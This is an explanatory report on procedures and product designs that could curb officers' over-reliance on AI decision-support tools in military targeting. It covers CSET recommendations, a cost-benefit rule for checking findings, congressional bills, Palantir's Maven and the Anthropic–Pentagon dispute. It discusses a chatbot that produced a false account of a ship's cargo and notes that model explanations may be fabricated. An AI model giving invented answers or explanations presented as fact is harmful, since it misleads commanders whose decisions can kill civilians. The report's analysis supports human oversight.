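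A commander's task may be easier to remember than a Patriot operator's. She doesn't have to master a complicated console, and asking "Who has seen the original report?" will still be useful when the software changes. But an annual course won't keep up with the Pentagon's 30-day target for bringing in new models. Short exercises with each new model would be more useful, if her superiors give her staff time for them.

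## What checks can a headquarters and a defence ministry require?

Officers can follow a written procedure even after forgetting much of their training, and their successors can use it too. In 2025, CSET recommended five procedures for units that use decision-support systems: limits on when and where they may use a system, qualified operators, recurring certification of the whole unit, a responsible AI officer, and records of incidents. A headquarters can add four more: labels on AI-made content, independent verification, a named dissenter, and planned work without the tool. CSET based its recommendations on analysis rather than trials in a headquarters, so the case for all nine procedures rests mainly on reasoning about how they would work.

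### Before anyone relies on the tool

CSET wants commanders to set the time, place and context in which their units may use a system. A half-page order could do this by naming the system and its version, listing the tasks and terrain testers have tried it on, and stating which decisions its output may support. For the software that identified the eleven trucks, the order might let staff use a night-time finding to redirect a drone but not to approve a strike.

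The order should also set the score at which the software reports a target. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli reviewers had only seconds to check each target Lavender identified were probably wrong. They think the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had accepted.

CSET recommends role-specific exams for operators involved in lethal operations. An analyst might have to find the original source of every claim in a summary, while an officer who sends targets to the artillery might have to show that she knows what happens once she approves one. The Pentagon's plan to field new models within 30 days of release complicates this. Units would spend much of their time on exams if operators had to requalify for every new model, but without any retesting, an analyst could hold a valid certificate for a model her unit no longer uses. A short retest on the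 tasks where the new model behaves differently is a reasonable compromise.

Qualified people can still fail as a group, for instance if each assumes that someone else has checked, so certification tests the whole staff. An outside team could give a headquarters a night's worth of old findings, some with planted errors, and count how many of the errors reach the commander. CSET wants units to repeat the process regularly and share their performance figures with data scientists and testers. The certificate should depend on those figures, because the Patriot unit that Hawley's team watched completed its training events without reaching the required standard. It should also lapse when many of the trained people leave.

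### Between the software and the commander

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input and record the models and versions they used. A person must approve any AI-made change to a safety-critical function. The same duties would suit intelligence reports. An analyst would mark each claim that came from a model, name the model, and name whoever checked the claim against its source.

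A note on one sentence, such as "cargo identified by chatbot, manifest not checked", gives the commander something to ask about. To stop such notes from disappearing in the next summary, a headquarters could forbid anyone to delete one without doing the missing check. A general label such as "produced with AI" would help much less. In an office where staff must run every product through AI at least once, every product would carry the label and readers would soon ignore it.

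Before releasing a report, a headquarters can require independent verification of any finding that could lead to a strike or a boarding. A second person would examine the raw evidence, preferably before reading the software's conclusion, to avoid anchoring on it. This takes more skilled labour than the other checks, so staff have to reserve it for the most important findings.

A commander can also give one officer on each shift the job of arguing against the software's main finding. The dissenter gets the raw material, a few minutes and the right to speak before the decision, and both the objection and the commander's answer go in the log. Amoroso and colleagues note that a failed override can bring personal blame, but the dissenter has less reason to fear this because objecting is her duty. Other staff may discount her objections for the same reason. Rotating the job would help, as would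 recording how often the dissenter turned out to be right.

### Learning what the tool gets wrong

CSET compares the role of the responsible AI officer to the safety programmes that military units already run. This officer passes on new information about a system, teaches colleagues, documents failures and reports them to a higher authority. Reporting upward is the hardest of these duties, since a commander whose decision caused an incident has a reason to hide it. If the job goes to a junior captain as an extra task, she may lack the time and the standing to report her colonel.

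A useful incident record includes which system and version gave the output, what the user asked, what turned out to be true, and how anyone found out. Records should also cover errors that staff caught in time, because these are more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults. The US National Archives has advised agencies to keep AI outputs as records if they rely on them in decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. A headquarters also has to count how often it uses the system, because ten wrong identifications would be alarming in 100 uses but might be acceptable in 100,000.

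Planned work without the tool keeps old skills in use and reveals errors of omission, which the other checks mostly miss. Once a month, for example, one shift could build its target list by hand from the same raw material. Suppose that the software lists 40 targets, the staff find 30, and 24 appear on both lists. If all the targets are real, the software found 24 of the staff's 30, or 80 percent, so it probably misses about a fifth of what is there. If the two methods also miss targets independently, the estimated total is

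40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two lists together contain 46 different targets, so about four are on neither list. The true number could be higher, because a well-hidden launcher is hard for both people and software to find.

### What to check when time is short

No staff can check every finding thoroughly. A simple rule is to check if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *D*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *q* is the chance that the check finds the error, *L* is the cost of acting on the wrong output, and *D* is the cost of the delay. *L* and *D* must be in the same units, such as expected deaths or points on a scale that the commander and her lawyer have agreed in advance. The rule simplifies the earlier comparison of lives saved and lost by checking, though *q* has a different meaning here.

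Suppose *p* is 0.05, *q* is 0.6 and *D* is 10. If acting on a wrong output would cause a loss of 1,000, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 30, which is more than *D*, so staff should make it. If the loss would be only 100, the check is worth 3 and they should skip it. The first two rows below show these cases, and all the values are invented.

| Finding and check | *p* | *q* | *L* | *p* × *q* × *L* | *D* | Check? |
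|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned strike on a building | 0.05 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 30 | 10 | Yes |
| Route for a supply convoy | 0.05 | 0.6 | 100 | 3 | 10 | No |
| The same route, in terrain where the software often fails | 0.4 | 0.6 | 100 | 24 | 10 | Yes |
| The same strike, with only a second look at the same screen | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 10 | No |
| Missile apparently approaching the base | 0.05 | 0.6 | 1,000 | 30 | 500 | No |

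The result for the second look means that looking at the same screen again is a poor check. Staff still need to check the strike before approving it, but with a better method.

Delay often does little harm until a deadline is close. The commander with the eleven trucks could spend two of her ten minutes asking where the messages came from while the artillery prepared to fire, and lose almost nothing.

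The rule doesn't replace the legal duty to take feasible precautions, which applies whatever the result of the calculation. Following the rule also won't help anyone find a rocket unit that the software didn't report.

### Who supplies the error rate?

A commander can usually estimate *L* and *D* fairly well, because they depend on things she has studied throughout her career, such as what stands near a target and how fast an enemy can move. She can't estimate *p* by reading the page, because it depends on the conditions and on the version of the model. If she guesses 1 percent when the truth is 5 percent, she will value the check on the planned strike at 6 instead of 30 and skip it. Technical understanding would help her suspect that *p* had risen, but even an expert needs test results to estimate it.

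The institution therefore has to measure *p* for her. If auditors examine 200 past findings of the same kind and find 10 errors, the best estimate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.4 to 9 percent. The planned strike is worth checking anywhere in that range, since even 2.4 percent gives a value of about 14. If they examine only 20 findings and find one error, the estimate is still 5 percent, but the interval is about 0.1 to 25 percent, which could justify either checking or not checking. A ministry can combine audits from many units to get the larger sample. Where nobody has measured *p* for a task, staff should treat the output only as a lead to follow up.

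The Pentagon seems poorly prepared to supply such figures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets. Three of the officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KIOS's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, issued in 2021, encourage such monitoring, but GAO review director Alissa Czyz said the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. The survey is only a rough guide because some of the projects were at an early stage and the Pentagon has more than 300.

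The office that should help these projects is also short of people. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The office's working council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told the GAO they had faced problems during the gap that closer collaboration could have eased.

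### The Chinese ship report, check by check

Each of the nine checks might have stopped the false report on the Chinese ship's cargo at a different point.

| Check | Where it might have stopped the report |
|---|---|
| Limits on use | Before the analyst asked, if an order had barred staff from using a chatbot as the only source for identifying weapons cargo |
| Qualified operators | When the answer arrived, if the analyst had passed a test on invented answers and knew to compare it with the manifest |
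| Unit certification | Months earlier, if an exercise with a false cargo report had shown that nobody traced such reports to their source |
| Responsible AI officer | After any earlier errors, by warning analysts about them |
| Incident records | After the same errors, by giving commanders an error rate for this kind of question |
| Labels | When commanders read the report, by telling them that a chatbot had identified the cargo |
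| Independent verification | Before release, when a second person read the manifest |
| Named dissenter | At the planning meeting, by asking which document identified the cargo |
| Work without the tool | During the analysis, if practice with manifests had made the answer look odd |

Independent verification would have been the most likely to catch the mistake, because officials did find it once they examined the underlying intelligence. A label would have taken the least effort. But limits and labels both depend on the analyst who used the chatbot, who may ignore a limit or leave off a label when in a hurry. Work without the tool would probably have helped least with this report.

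The checking rule would have favoured a check even without a good estimate of *p*. Suppose that a wrongful boarding costs 10,000, that reading the manifest has a 90 percent chance of exposing an error, and that following the ship for another hour costs 10. The check is then worthwhile if

*p* > 10 / (0.9 × 10,000) ≈ 0.0011

A commander could have justified skipping the check only if she believed the report had less than about a 1 in 900 chance of being wrong. When an error would do great harm and a delay would do little, she doesn't need to know much about the software to see that she should check.

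Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate this case and the Minab strike, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They want strong standards for analysts to ensure that no intelligence report contains AI-generated errors. No procedure can guarantee that, but a common standard could require checks that an inspector can later audit.

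### Which rules cover decision support?

A ministry can make these checks compulsory, but the most developed rules concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, is the main American example. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials. The directive does not cover software that only recommends targets for people to approve.

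The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon revise the directive to cover AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That includes software for planning operations, developing targets and matching weapons to them. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change".

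The Senate committee approved its own version on 10 June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI that emphasises human judgment and responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the committee's version would write the Pentagon's review process into law, with testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports. The final law could change or drop any of these provisions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill, *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on secure and accountable use of AI by the Pentagon.

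The US defence act for 2026, already in force, contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Many are meant to speed up adoption, while others require the Pentagon to develop standards and policies (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The act also created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials.

Outside the United States, the broadest text is the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It isn't legally binding, but it covers military AI in general, including decision support. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that states should train the people who use or approve military AI, partly to reduce automation bias. The UN talks cover only lethal autonomous weapons, but their provisional text of May 2025 also calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate"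 automation bias.

| Rule | Does it cover decision support? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No, only weapons | In force in the US military |
| Pentagon's responsible AI tenets | Yes | Memo, not an instruction |
| House committee's 2027 bill | Yes, by extending the directive | Not law in this form |
| Senate committee's 2027 bill | It covers military AI, but how far it reaches decision support is unclear | Not law in this form |
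| 2023 Political Declaration | Yes | Not legally binding |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No, only weapons | Provisional text |
| Law of war | Yes, because it applies to every attack | Binding |

Amoroso and colleagues argue that existing international law supports a duty to keep meaningful human control over decision support. They would prefer a treaty that spells out this duty in requirements for design, training and clearly divided responsibility. If there is no treaty, they want states to put the same requirements into national doctrine and military manuals.

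American doctrine may be moving the other way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of the military's targeting doctrine. The revision describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas now a person initiates them. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If software started the action, many of the checks described here would come too late, just as a second look comes too late when a Patriot battery is in automatic mode.

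### The September testimony and the May review

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission considered decision-support systems alongside autonomous weapons at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* on 16 September 2026. The commission is a House of Representatives body that can hold hearings but can't pass legislation. According to Oliverio, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

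The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or a company that builds these systems, so the hearing was better suited to identifying gaps in the rules than to showing how commands apply them.

The DoD Inspector General's (2026) review, published on 13 May, provides firmer evidence about procedures, although it wasn't about AI. It covered the Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. It had not fully completed any objective by its own deadline, the end of September 2025. After officials proposed major changes to the plan, parts of the department stopped paying for a platform to manage data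 on civilian harm, lost or reassigned many of the specialists, and stopped holding steering committee meetings. As of April 2026, the defense secretary had still not announced a decision on those proposals.

The inspector general warned that the department might not comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The inspector general recommended that the Pentagon's policy chief make a plan to ensure compliance, but he disagreed that he needed one, and the recommendation remains unresolved. A former head of harm assessment at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre called the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026).

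These cuts also affect the checks on AI, because the specialists and the data platform could have helped auditors find the mistaken strikes they need to estimate *p*. The Intercept notes that on the day the review appeared, the top US commander in the Iran war said the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.

### Do the checks cost too much time?

Checks slow a force down, and an enemy may not use any. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, favours oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls shouldn't constrain AI so much that the military misses opportunities. He expects the hard part will be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the software improves.

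Much of the work of these checks takes place before any deadline. Limits, qualifications and certification add no time to the decision itself. Independent verification does, but the checking rule limits how much by selecting which findings to verify. A headquarters that receives 1,000 findings a day and spends ten minutes verifying each one needs about 167 staff hours a day, or 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. If the rule selects 100 of them, two officers can do nearly all the verification.

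A War on the Rocks article proposes using AI to improve the review of strikes, on the grounds that existing review can't keep up with a thousand a day. Software could find relevant precedents, flag problems for allies, or act as a "live red team" that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The article acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. Because models tend to make the same mistakes, a red team's objections are most useful if a person answers them using other evidence. Commanders would still have to judge some questions that no algorithm can settle. The article's example is whether a lawful strike on an enemy leader is worth making when it would almost certainly end secret ceasefire talks.

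Mistakes also slow a force down, since it wastes weapons and may have to suspend operations while it investigates. Officials at US combatant commands told the inspector general that cutting the civilian-harm staff reduced readiness and put missions at greater risk. Owen Daniels of CSET similarly argues in Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI.

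Amoroso and colleagues go further, arguing that states should restrain the race to fight at AI speed. That could work where a force sets its own pace, but a state that slows down alone may worry that its rivals won't.

A more practical answer to Bender's concern is to give each restriction an expiry date and renew it only if the latest audit supports it. If *p* for planned strikes fell from 5 percent to 1 percent, the value of the check in the example would fall from 30 to 6, below the harm from delay. The rule would then no longer require that check, although the law of war might.

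## What can the companies that build the systems do?

An audit can measure how often a system is wrong, but the company that builds the system largely decides whether a commander sees that figure when she needs it. With a better product, even one using the same AI model, her page about the eleven trucks could have shown when the last drone video was recorded, that the two intercepted messages were really one, and that nobody had tested the software on moving vehicles at night.

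### Uncertainty, sources and old data

A display of uncertainty is most useful if it changes with the conditions. In a 2006 experiment, McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots in a flight simulator an automated aid that advised them on how to handle ice on the aircraft. Pilots who also saw a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a decision when the advice was bad.

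A system's average accuracy can hide how badly it performs in some conditions. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. On a foggy night, an officer who knew only the average would have expected at least twice as many correct identifications as she got. The software may well have improved since.

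To show where information came from, a product can count original sources instead of reports. It would give each observation an identifier and attach that identifier to every summary that uses the observation, so the screen could show "two reports, one source". This fails if someone retypes a message without its identifier.

Software can easily warn about old data, but officers may ignore the warnings. The Decoder notes that American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. A warning on every record older than two years could cover much of such a target list, and officers would soon click past it. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the strikes on Iran. A supplier could instead block approval of a strike on a building until a named officer has looked at a recent picture of it.

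### Explanations and first judgments

Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and didn't make them more accurate than simpler AI assistance did.

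In the Israeli targeting experiment, explanations reduced officers' aversion to the system. This is an improvement only if the officers accepted more of its good advice without accepting more of the bad, so the result is hard to interpret. A language model's explanation deserves particular caution because it may be fabricated. A cropped image of the supposed launch rails would be more useful, since an officer can look at it and disagree with the system's identification.

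Designers can also hide the machine's answer until the user has given her own, which helped under time pressure in Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments. Buçinca and colleagues tested similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including one that made people decide first and one that made them wait for the AI's answer. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the advice and an explanation. They don't eliminate over-reliance, since participants in the simulated drone missions committed to an answer first and still often changed it to match random advice.

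Buçinca and colleagues also found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. This is a commercial problem because the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy ties future funding largely to how much people use a system. A supplier that adds an irritating but effective check may lose users to a rival that leaves it out.

### When should software decline to answer?

Suppose a system produces 1,000 findings and 100 are wrong. If it gives no answer in the 200 hardest cases, which contain 60 of the errors, the error rate among the remaining 800 falls from 10 percent to 5 percent. The staff must then examine the 200 cases themselves or leave them unresolved. That is manageable for a planned strike, but much harder when the trucks are ten minutes from a town.

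The system also has to identify the hard cases, and its own confidence score is a poor guide to them. A simpler method is to compare the current sensor, terrain, weather, time of day and model version with a list of tested combinations. If the combination isn't on the list, the software can show the picture without a label. A commander could still choose to see the label, and the software would record that choice.

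### Automate, assist or leave it to people

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) examines when software should decide alone, when it should advise a person, and when it should leave the person to decide without help. The paper, by economists at MIT and the Wharton School, is the most systematic recent study of these choices.

The researchers paid online participants to judge whether statements were true or false. Participants saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, could search the web, and moved a slider to give their own probability. They learned the right answer after each statement. In the first stage, everyone saw the AI's assessment. The researchers used the results to estimate *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people judge correctly when the AI puts the probability of truth at *x*.

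If the software decides alone, it is right with probability *x* when it answers "true" and 1 − *x* when it answers "false". It should therefore decide alone, if accuracy is all that matters, when

*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

For example, suppose the AI gives a statement a 95 percent chance of being true. The software will be right 95 percent of the time if it answers "true". If people who see that figure are right only 88 percent of the time, their involvement makes the result worse. At 55 percent, the software alone is barely better than a coin toss, and a person who does some research can easily beat it. (The two figures for people and software here are invented.)

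In the second stage, each participant judged 40 new statements, eight under each of five policies. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with its assessment. Hiding the assessment for those uncertain cases made no detectable difference, so almost all the benefit came from dividing the cases well between the AI and people. When people had to make every decision, they did significantly better with the AI's assessment than without it.

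In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, people generally gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information. This was almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own information, since they gave about the right weight to the AI itself. Confident predictions also made them try less hard, but their own judgments got only slightly worse as a result. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, in which effort fell so much that people did better overall with a less precise AI.

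These results support the view that over-trust isn't the only danger, but they don't transfer easily to a headquarters. The researchers gave participants calibrated probabilities, which required a database of correct answers, while the commander has only the words "high confidence". The participants' own judgments also added information because they were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). An officer whose evidence all comes through the same software can add much less. The researchers also counted every error equally, but striking a convoy of aid trucks is far worse than taking a second look at a launcher.

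A military supplier could still apply the method to lower-stakes work, such as deciding which images an analyst should see first. Someone would also have to check a sample of the images that the software put last, to find errors of omission. The comparison relevant to strike decisions is the one in which people decide everything, and there a "stoplight" policy with three levels of AI assessment did about as well as the full range of probabilities. That seems encouraging for simple displays, but participants saw the three levels as numerical probabilities, so the experiment didn't test coloured lights or phrases such as "likely true".

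The best division of work between people and AI will also change as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best design would still send some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. That estimate applies to checking facts against known answers. In targeting, the question of who should answer for a strike would remain even if the model were very accurate.

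### What Palantir changed after Minab

Palantir added an AI check to Maven after the school strike. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the check re-examines the intelligence behind a target, looks for reasons to disqualify it, and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said it has already caught some anomalies, according to the Bloomberg report carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). These claims rest on one unnamed source, which is weak support, and nobody has published how many anomalies the check caught, how many it missed, or how often it raised a false alarm.

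Palantir has built something of this kind, according to its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, who appeared on *Face the Nation* on 11 October (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High* quotes him as saying that the company had built AI that "double checks more of the work outside the process that we own". He also said Bloomberg's account of over-reliance on Maven was wrong and that he thought human error was the likely cause, but he advised people to wait for the final investigation.

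The new check could help catch the kind of error that led to the strike, but it could also encourage over-trust. Some Central Command staff had already expected Maven to flag old intelligence when it wasn't designed to. Now that it does some of this work, they have more reason to assume that unflagged intelligence is current. Suppose that 100 target records are wrong and the staff normally catch 50 of them. A new check catches 40 first, which leaves 60 for the staff. If they still catch half, only 30 errors get through. But if they relax and catch just 10, then 50 get through, as many as before. If they catch fewer than 10, more errors get through than without the check.

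Palantir could reduce this risk by telling its users the miss rate and checking each target against evidence from outside the military's databases. Maven's map already outlines schools and other protected sites, but only those that someone has recorded.

The company also has to avoid creating false expectations. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users of such tools often understand the arrangement differently from what the contract says. The contract's wording won't correct that belief, but a line on the approval screen might, such as "Maven has not checked whether this building is still in military use".

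Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports a claim by Palantir's Sankar that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If the two weeks were ten eight-hour days, the labour per strike fell from four hours to 14.4 seconds. Sankar also argues that AI makes safety checks more consistent, and other staff may review the targets separately. The method's safety depends on those checks, because 14.4 seconds is too short for the planner to verify a target.

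Palantir has made civilian protection part of its appeal to a divided Washington, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, found no evidence that military AI reduced harm in Somalia during Maven's early years. Civilian harm there rose after the AI was introduced, though the rise may have had other causes, and Maven has changed a great deal since then.

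### What developers publish, allow and teach

Buyers need error rates for particular tasks, conditions and model versions, but few are public. The Brennan Center notes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. Scale AI did publish unflattering results in *MA-Bench*, the mission-analysis test. A supplier that can't publish its results for a classified system could still give them to the units that use it.

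Suppliers could help by sending such results with each new version. A Pentagon official said the department had recently put a version of Google's Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. A headquarters can hardly test the new model on its own tasks in that time. The developer could at least list the tasks on which the new version does worse than the old one.

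Developers' usage policies mostly list forbidden purposes, with some exceptions for governments. They don't address over-trust, so an analyst can obey such a policy completely and still believe a chatbot's false account of a ship's cargo. Anthropic announced in 2024 that it could let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis while keeping its bans on designing weapons and on domestic surveillance. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policy the same year.

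The companies can do more to train and support users, especially as general chatbots reach people with no technical background. OpenAI offers ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that the company says about 3 million people use. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that leaders need to learn when to use particular kinds of AI. He pointed out that the chatbot in the Chinese ship case wasn't designed for targeting. Tyler Saltsman, the head of EdgeRunner AI, prefers small models trained for specific military missions. He has a commercial interest because his company sells them, but a narrower product would be easier to test.

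Palantir has staff with security clearances, including former senior officers, at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa. Their job is to keep the software running, but they are also well placed to notice when officers misunderstand it. The Pentagon could require them to report these misunderstandings to someone outside both the company and the command.

### Can a supplier set conditions?

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how much power a supplier has. Pentagon officials say Anthropic first presented 25 pages of restrictions, which the two sides reduced to two over several months. In a February 2026 meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Hegseth the company needed assurances that its products would not be used for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued publicly that current models weren't reliable enough for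 such weapons. He also said that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

Hegseth replied that Raytheon doesn't tell the military how to use its missiles. Under the January strategy, officials already had to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. When Amodei refused to give way, the department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it, as Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reports.

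A federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against the designation of Anthropic in March, and Prior (2026) reports in *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* that a judge later blocked it permanently. But the rulings didn't require the military to use Claude, and the Pentagon replaced it. Sankar says the department now relies on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and on open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. A customer can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so the developer can neither watch how people use it nor withdraw it.

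A supplier has more influence if its product is hard to replace. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that, despite the ban, the National Security Agency has been using versions of Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on an "experimental" basis.

OpenAI accepted terms that differ from Anthropic's position mainly by tying the limit on weapons to the government's rules instead of adding a stricter one. OpenAI says the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not for domestic mass surveillance, and not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It says it can enforce these limits partly by running the models in its own cloud with its own safety software, and that later changes to the rules won't loosen the agreement. Google had already removed from its principles, in February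 2025, a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

Anthropic's two conditions matter for autonomous weapons and surveillance, but they would have done little about over-trust. People made the final decision in both the Chinese ship case and the Minab strike. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both conditions, an officer could still have approved a bad target based on an old record.

### Who should decide?

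Hegseth's argument is strong. Voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a government, so a company that could withdraw its software during a war would have power over soldiers' lives without answering to anyone voters elected. Companies also know less than commanders about an operation. Amodei said in June that he didn't know whether Claude had played any part in the Minab strike, according to Clubic. Palantir's Louis Mosley told the BBC that responsibility for military operations is "not our role", Dataconomy reported.

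But the comparison with Raytheon supports a narrower duty for suppliers. A missile manufacturer doesn't choose the targets, but it tells the buyer how far the missile flies and how often it fails. An AI company can likewise state where its product works, refuse to advertise it for anything else, and design it to withhold labels outside tested conditions. The government can still override the limit, but an official will find it harder to claim afterwards that nobody knew about it.

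Suppliers have a financial reason to say less about their systems' faults. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion, and its shares reached a record high in the week before Sankar's interview. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that making Maven a program of record would give it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Stable funding could make Palantir less afraid to admit faults, or could make it harder for the Pentagon to end the contract if Palantir doesn't admit them. The contract could require Palantir to report error rates and could fund independent testers to check them.

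Lawfare argues that the main fault behind the Minab strike was in how the Defense Department selects targets, and that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly if it commits to doing so. A company can make an on-screen warning hard to ignore, but only the department can give an officer enough time to act on it and protect her if the delay lets a real launcher escape.
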